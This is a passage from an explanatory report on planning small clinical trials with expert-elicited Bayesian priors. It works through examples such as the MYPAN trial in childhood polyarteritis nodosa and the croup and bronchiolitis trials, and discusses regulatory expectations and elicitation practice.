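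| Sceptical | 0.51 | 18% | 0.3% |
| Experts' pool, as a single bell curve | 0.31 | 39% | 4% |
| Enthusiastic | 0.21 | 53% | 13% |

Using the experts' prior for both planning and analysis makes success more likely but raises the false-positive rate from 2.5% to about 4%. This is one reason regulators want to see such calculations before a trial starts. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, reads the FDA's draft guidance as asking sponsors to justify their priors and success criteria and to calculate in advance how often the design will give wrong answers. According to Penn, the draft also asks them to show that their conclusions hold under other reasonable priors.

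In a small study, a prior can easily matter more than the data. With 289 people per arm, the chance of convincing the sceptic is 58%, almost the same as the 61% chance of a conventional significant result. With 60 per arm, the chance of convincing the sceptic is only 18%, and the chance that the enthusiast's 95% interval will lie below 0.2, the smallest gain worth the fees, is 2%. So the training study has about an 80% chance of leaving both of them unconvinced.

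The team could report its results under a range of priors, which Spiegelhalter calls a "community" of prior distributions in *Incorporating Bayesian Ideas Into Health Care Evaluation*. The team should choose these priors before seeing the data, because someone who chooses afterwards can usually find a prior that gives the answer they want.

### Once data arrive

**Checking for conflict.** If the results are very unlikely under the prior, something is wrong with the prior, the study or both. Penn's software uses a check proposed by the statistician George Box, which compares the estimate with the forecast made before the study:

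z = (estimate − prior mean) / √(prior variance + SE²)

In Penn's invented cancer trial, two experts' pooled prior for the response rate has a mean of 36% and a standard deviation of 11 points. At an interim look, 18 of 40 patients have responded, or 45%, which gives a z of 0.67. The p-value, the probability of a z at least that far from zero in either direction, is 0.50, so there is no sign of conflict between the prior and the data.

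But this check rarely catches a bad prior in a small study. For the training study, it would signal conflict at the 5% level only if the estimate fell below −0.35 or above 0.82. If the course has no effect, that has about a 3% chance of happening, so passing the check is almost no evidence that the experts were right.

The team might recalculate the sample size it needs after seeing results from 30 people per arm. At that point, the standard error is 0.26. If the true effect is 0.3, an estimate one standard error too high would put the sample needed for 80% power at 50 people per arm, and an estimate one standard error too low would put it at about 9,000. Choosing the final size from the interim effect can also raise the false-positive rate unless the team adjusts the final test. Re-estimating only the standard deviation of the scores is much safer.

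Suppose the team stops for futility after 30 people per arm if the new course is doing no better than the usual one. The pooled prior gives a 25% chance of stopping, which would save half of the $30,000. The rule lowers power by less than half a percentage point at any true effect, because a study that starts this badly would rarely have reached significance. A stricter rule, stopping if the estimate is below 0.2, would cut power at a true effect of 0.3 from 38% to 35%.

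The larger drawback is that the team learns less. If it stops with an estimate of −0.1, the 95% interval runs from −0.61 to 0.41, so the course could still be well worth its fees. The results also take six months to arrive, and by then the team may have enrolled all 120 people, so stopping would save little.

A team can use a sceptical prior to guard against stopping too early for success. Freedman, Spiegelhalter and Parmar illustrate this in *The what, why and how of bayesian clinical trials monitoring*, using a colorectal cancer trial. Halfway through the training study, the estimate would have to reach 0.88 for the sceptic's interval to exclude zero. The experts give that about a 3% chance, so the study would almost never stop early for success.

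### Whether the experts still add anything

After all this shrinking, a critic could reasonably ask why the team doesn't skip the experts and use the distribution of past effects. Bowen's comparison of scientists' predictions with a rule that always predicts no effect supports this objection. For the flu messages, the average squared error was 64 for the scientists and 4.8 for the rule.

But those were raw forecasts from individuals, and averaging and halving them would have made them more accurate. The flu forecast would have been 2.25 extra vaccinations per 100 people, against an actual 2.1. The nudge-unit forecasts would have missed by 0.9 points, compared with 1.6 for predicting no effect. Only the gym forecasts would still have been less accurate than the rule. However, a planner could have got much of this improvement just by knowing the average effect of past nudges.

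What experts can add beyond that average depends on how well they can tell better treatments from worse ones. If r is the correlation between their forecasts and the true effects of similar treatments, then

standard deviation after consulting them = standard deviation of past effects × √(1 − r²)

Consulting the experts narrows the prior by only 13% if the correlation is 0.5, and by 36% if it is 0.77. The 0.77 figure comes from the large experiment on online workers and is probably close to the best case.

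A team that bases its prior on past trials still has to decide which ones are similar to its own. Average power is 28% in one set of medical trials and 50% in another, and the team can't use a formula to determine which set a new treatment belongs to. Van Zwet and colleagues expect some statisticians to reject the idea that a new trial is comparable with tens of thousands of others. They suggest treating the Cochrane average as a minimum for the chance of success when a team has good reasons for optimism, and as a maximum when it has reasons for pessimism.

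Gelman and colleagues argue that even a completely new kind of treatment can often be placed in some broader class. An experiment to measure the speed of light, for example, belongs with other attempts to measure physical constants. The broader the class, the less informative its average is about the particular treatment, and the more useful an expert's specific knowledge becomes. The training team could not have learned from a database of past trials that the new course drops its practice sessions.

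If the team can find a few dozen evaluations of similar courses, it should start from the distribution of their effect sizes and ask the experts to justify any departure from it. If it can't, the experts' prior is the best starting point, and the team should plan on the halved medians unless its experts have a track record that supports a smaller correction.

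## Small trials planned with elicited priors

Medical researchers have used elicited priors to plan real trials, some even smaller than the invented training study. The best documented is MYPAN, a trial in childhood polyarteritis nodosa. The disease inflames the blood vessels, affects about one child in a million, and is nearly always fatal without treatment.

### MYPAN

The standard drug, cyclophosphamide, works but can cause infertility and cancer. Mycophenolate is probably safer, so doctors would prefer it even if it were slightly less effective. The investigators wanted to know whether it was *non-inferior*, meaning that its six-month remission rate was no more than 10 percentage points below cyclophosphamide's.

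Hampson, Whitehead and colleagues (2015) report in *Elicitation of Expert Prior Opinion* that a conventional trial with 90% power would have needed 513 children per arm. The planners expected to find about 14 suitable children a year across Europe, so that trial would have taken more than 70 years. They settled for 40 children and a Bayesian analysis. Hampson and colleagues call this approach a last resort and warn that its conclusions can't be as firm as a full-sized trial's.

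The organisers wrote to medical societies and 81 clinics, and 15 specialists from nine countries came to a two-day meeting with four statisticians. Doctors needed to have seen an average of only one case every two years to qualify. Most of the 15 worked at hospitals later listed as trial centres.

The experts first practised on a jar of coloured blocks, as the BARJDM doctors later did. As volunteers drew blocks, a screen showed how the experts' guesses should change. Each expert then answered the four questions described earlier, about the remission rate on cyclophosphamide and the chances that mycophenolate was better or much worse. Their answers varied widely. One expert gave mycophenolate a 63% chance of having the higher remission rate, and another gave it 10%.

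The group discussed the answers, starting with the most extreme, and considered the result overnight before agreeing on a prior. Under this prior, mycophenolate had a 30% chance of being better and a 30% chance of being more than 10 points worse, and so a 70% chance of being non-inferior.

The experts were unsure how many children would recover on cyclophosphamide, and their prior for that rate was equivalent to data from only five patients. They were much surer about how the two drugs compared. Their prior for the comparison was equivalent to data from 39 children per arm, almost twice the size of the planned trial, even though they had already made it less certain after seeing how many patients it represented.

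On the second day, the organisers introduced MYCYC, a trial of the same two drugs in 140 people with a related disease, nearly all of them adults. Before revealing its results, which weren't yet public, they asked the experts how far remission rates in its patients might differ from those in children with polyarteritis nodosa. The answers determined how much weight the MYCYC data received. Its 70 patients per arm added the equivalent of 12 patients to the prior for the cyclophosphamide rate and nine per arm to the prior for the comparison between the drugs.

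This order matters because an expert who has already seen the results can call them relevant just because she likes them. The experts' answers also had a large effect, since the adult data would have added almost nothing if the experts had been very unsure how the two groups of patients compared.

| Remission within six months | Cyclophosphamide (90% range) | Mycophenolate (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
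| Experts' prior | 70% (30% to 91%) | 65% (21% to 90%) |
| Prior with the adult data | 74% (51% to 86%) | 71% (45% to 85%) |
| After the MYPAN trial | 75% (57% to 86%) | 71% (51% to 83%) |

The experts saw MYCYC remission rates of 74% on cyclophosphamide and 73% on mycophenolate. *Update in the Management of ANCA-Associated Vasculitis*, a later review, gives the published rates as 61% and 67%, perhaps because the two analyses counted remission differently. If the experts had seen the published rates, their prior for cyclophosphamide would have been several points lower. The review also reports more relapses after mycophenolate, which the MYPAN prior couldn't reflect because it covered only remission.

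The prior that included the adult data gave a 77% chance that mycophenolate was non-inferior to cyclophosphamide. Hampson and colleagues consider recommending mycophenolate if this probability exceeded 80% after a trial of 40 children. In practice, this is close to recommending it whenever at least as many children recover on mycophenolate as on cyclophosphamide.

The statisticians showed the experts how possible results would change their prior. By a rough calculation from the published priors, if 14 of 20 children recovered on each drug, the probability of non-inferiority would rise only to about 83%. If 14 recovered on cyclophosphamide but only seven on mycophenolate, the probability would fall to about 25%, and the estimated gap between the drugs would be about 15 percentage points instead of the observed 35. So the trial could have changed the experts' minds, but only if one drug did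 much better than the other.

With 20 children per arm, the rule has a 62% chance of recommending mycophenolate if it is truly non-inferior (its expected power). If the true rates were 70% and 60%, right at the limit, the rule would still recommend mycophenolate 29% of the time, compared with the 2.5% a conventional trial would allow. The error rate is so high because the prior starts just below the threshold and data from 40 children can't change it much.

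The trial enrolled 11 children. Its entry in the public trial registry ISRCTN, *Mycophenolate mofetil versus cyclophosphamide for the induction of remission* (2014), lists 36 hospitals and a recruitment period from November 2014 to June 2019. *Mycophenolate Mofetil Versus Cyclophosphamide for Remission Induction in Childhood Polyarteritis Nodosa* reports that four of the six children on mycophenolate and four of the five on cyclophosphamide went into remission. Combining these results with prior opinion, it concludes that remission rates on the two drugs are similar.

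That conclusion rests almost entirely on the prior, because the data from the 11 children get only about a tenth of the weight in the comparison between the drugs. Without the prior, the 95% interval for the remission rate would be 22% to 96% on mycophenolate and 28% to 99% on cyclophosphamide. The adult data had narrowed the range for cyclophosphamide by 26 percentage points, and the new trial narrowed it by another six.

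The trial did provide some information on questions the experts hadn't been asked. Children on mycophenolate reached remission sooner, after a median of 7 weeks instead of 18, and reported a better quality of life. Two serious infections were probably linked to the drug. These findings are tentative because the trial included so few children.

The worst forecast in the plan was the number of children the trial would recruit. The organisers treated 40 as fixed and didn't elicit a prior for it. They could have asked each of the 15 specialists at the two-day meeting, most of whom would be recruiting for the trial, how many eligible children they had seen in the past five years.

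### Nephrotic syndrome

A trial of 70 children with nephrotic syndrome, a kidney disease, compared two treatments by how many patients went two years without a relapse. If each arm had 35 children and the true relapse-free rates were 50% and 70%, a conventional test would have about 41% power.

*Bayesian treatment comparison using parametric mixture priors computed from elicited histograms* describes how the statisticians turned 17 physicians' handmade histograms into a prior:

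1. They fitted a curve to each physician's histogram for each treatment.
2. They linked each physician's two curves through a pair of correlated "latent effects". These are unobserved quantities that represent how far the physician's expectations for each treatment differ from the group's. The link allows for physicians who are hopeful about one treatment because they are hopeful about these patients in general.
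3. They averaged the 17 linked priors, with a choice of three weighting schemes.

The result is a linear pool that covers both treatments at once, so it keeps the physicians' disagreements. The MYPAN organisers had rejected using a formula to combine the experts' priors because they thought they would have to measure each expert's competence, but equal weights would have avoided that. They also didn't want several priors that could lead to conflicting conclusions.

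The nephrotic syndrome method addresses that worry by showing how the conclusion would change if the prior were shifted or made more or less certain. A doctor who thinks the 17 physicians were too hopeful can look up the conclusion for a less hopeful prior. This seems more useful in a small trial than a single agreed conclusion, because the prior will strongly influence the result whichever method the team chooses.

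### Bronchiolitis and croup

Large trials can use elicited priors too. Two trials in emergency departments, which planned to enrol hundreds or thousands of children, elicited priors in online workshops. These followed the IDEA pattern, in which experts answer privately before and after a discussion. *Remote, real-time expert elicitation to determine the prior probability distribution* (Lan, Plint and colleagues) describes the first trial, in infants with bronchiolitis, a lung infection. *Remote, bivariate expert elicitation to determine the prior probability distribution* (Jiang, Aregbesola and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, in children with croup, which causes a barking cough.

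| | Bronchiolitis | Croup |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Epinephrine with dexamethasone, or placebo | A low or a standard dose of dexamethasone |
| Outcome | Admission to hospital | Return to the emergency department within a week |
| Physicians | 15, from four countries | 12, from two countries |
| Pooling | Linear pool, equal weights | Equal weights, with each physician's two answers linked |
| Target for the sample size | Average 95% interval shorter than 9 percentage points | 80% of the highest possible assurance, with a 4-point margin |
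| Planned sample | 820 (410 per arm) | 1,850 |

**Bronchiolitis.** The physicians disagreed a good deal, but North Americans and Australasians gave similar answers overall. On average, the physicians expected slightly fewer admissions with the drugs.

Their views on how often infants are admitted probably affected the sample size more than their views on the drugs did, because the width of the interval depends heavily on the admission rate. If the interval came from the data alone, 410 infants per arm would give a width of 9 points when about 12% are admitted, but 12 points when 25% are. The team's choice of a 9-point width also had a large effect, since a 6-point interval would need more than twice as many infants.

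**Croup.** Each physician read about a one-year-old boy with mild to moderate croup, then estimated how many of 100 similar children would return after each dose. All 12 physicians had prescribed the standard dose in the past year, but only two had prescribed the low dose. In the pooled prior, the median return rate was 6.4% for the standard dose and 8.2% for the low dose.

Jiang and colleagues used the method from the nephrotic syndrome trial to link the two doses. The resulting correlation of 0.40 reduced the standard deviation of the difference between the doses to 7.4 points. Treating the answers as independent would have given a standard deviation of about 9.6.

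The sample size also depended on the non-inferiority margin, which the experts at the workshops didn't choose. In December 2025, 20 months after the workshops, the team surveyed 60 physicians at the planned sites and used their median answer of 4 points. If the sample size were based on power at the prior's medians, a margin of 3 points would require more than three times as many children as a margin of 4, so a one-point change in the margin can affect the sample size more than any of the experts' answers.

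The 80% target is a share of the maximum assurance. The published curve for the difference implies about a 64% chance that the low dose is within the margin, and no trial could have a higher assurance than that. A target of 80% of the maximum is therefore an assurance of about 51%. This is a reasonable way to set a target that the prior allows, but a funder could easily mistake the 80% for the customary 80% power.

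The experts' medians were close to the results of one earlier trial, in which 5.9% of children returned after the standard dose and 8.8% after the low dose. Jiang and colleagues think this agreement with earlier evidence shows that the prior is reliable, but the experts had been sent that trial to read before the workshop, so the agreement mostly reflects that reading. One expert pointed out that the team could have based its prior on the existing meta-analysis instead. The researchers replied that the meta-analysis had only three relevant studies, and that physicians know how their own hospitals differ from the ones studied.

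### How often trials use elicitation

Elicitation is still unusual in clinical trials. Morgan and colleagues searched three databases in October 2024 and found 41 publications that described eliciting a prior for a treatment effect, or for how far to rely on related data, in enough detail to follow. The earliest was from 1996, and most have appeared since 2009. Only 28 were applications, about one a year, and the rest were about methods.

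This count is too low, because the reviewers could read only 251 of the 366 papers their search found and drug companies may not publish their elicitations. It also doesn't give the share of all trials that use elicitation, but that share must be tiny because there are so many randomised trials.

More than half of the 41 publications used some version of SHELF, and about 16 used chips and bins. Training was reported in 12 of the 14 publications on rare diseases but only 10 of the other 27, which makes sense because the prior has more influence on a small trial. Otherwise, the review found little difference between the methods used for rare and common diseases, and no publication had adapted a standard method to rare diseases.

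Jiang and colleagues describe less orderly practice in their primer on IDEA. Of the five rare-disease trials they list, four followed no established framework, and the fifth copied the one used in MYPAN. The two accounts could both be true if many teams use parts of SHELF without following all of it.

### What regulators accept

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2026 lists expert consensus among the possible sources of prior information but doesn't encourage sponsors to replace data with opinion. It suggests formal elicitation for the narrower purpose of deciding how much weight to give existing data. The FDA wants sponsors to consult it and fix the method before they begin an elicitation.

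The second day of the MYPAN meeting is a good model for deciding how much to borrow from earlier trials. The experts settled this before anyone had seen the results of those trials, which can be an advantage, according to the draft.

A sponsor that wants to use an informative prior in its main analysis must also explain why a trial without one isn't feasible. That would have been easy for MYPAN but harder for the croup trial, because croup is common. The draft isn't binding, and it mainly covers priors used in analysis rather than in planning.

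The available account of the European position is much older, from Hampson and colleagues in 2014. They reported that the European Medicines Agency's 2006 guideline on small trials accepted that less common statistical methods might be suitable if they made the results easier to interpret. They described regulators as cautious about informative priors in applications for new drugs, and added that many public-sector trials aim instead to improve the evidence for choices that doctors and patients already face.

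### People, time and missing details

MYPAN's meeting took 30 days of specialists' time and eight days of statisticians' time, not counting travel and preparation. The team also wrote its own software and tested it on statistics students. The croup workshops lasted 90 minutes each, so the 12 physicians gave 18 hours in total. Three or four facilitators ran each session.

The shorter format has its own drawbacks. The croup team had no time to teach the physicians about common biases or about what a subjective probability means. It invited 33 experts, including nine from Australia and New Zealand. None of those nine took part, partly because of the time difference, even though the trial will run in both countries.

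Jiang and colleagues list four roles: owner of the research question, coordinator, facilitator and analyst. In a small team, two people can share these roles. Jiang and colleagues also advise paying the experts and applying early for ethics approval. The croup team needed approval, but the MYPAN team didn't seek it, because its experts took part as investigators and became co-authors of the report.

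Arthritis Research UK, which funded MYPAN, limited its risk by paying in two stages. It first funded the elicitation and other preparation, and it would release the money for the trial only if the experts' prior supported going ahead. This arrangement is sensible for any small study, because the elicitation may show that no plausible result would change anyone's mind. It would have worked even better here if the first stage had also tested the recruitment forecast.

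Published reports often leave out details that a reader needs to judge the prior. Morgan and colleagues found that very few explained how the researchers fitted curves to the experts' answers, and only one compared several families of curves. The reports gave little or no explanation of why a team chose its number of experts.

The croup report is more complete than most, with every physician's answers from both rounds, but it still has gaps. The highest of the 12 estimates for the standard dose fell from 22% to 15% after the discussion, and nobody recorded whether that physician was persuaded by a good argument or just conformed to the group. The report also describes the sample size calculation in two ways. In one description, the simulated trials draw their return rates from the whole prior, which gives assurance, while in the other they use only the medians, which would give ordinary power.

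Neither the MYPAN report nor the croup report gives the cost of its elicitation, so a team deciding whether it can afford one has to estimate the cost from the hours the elicitation took.
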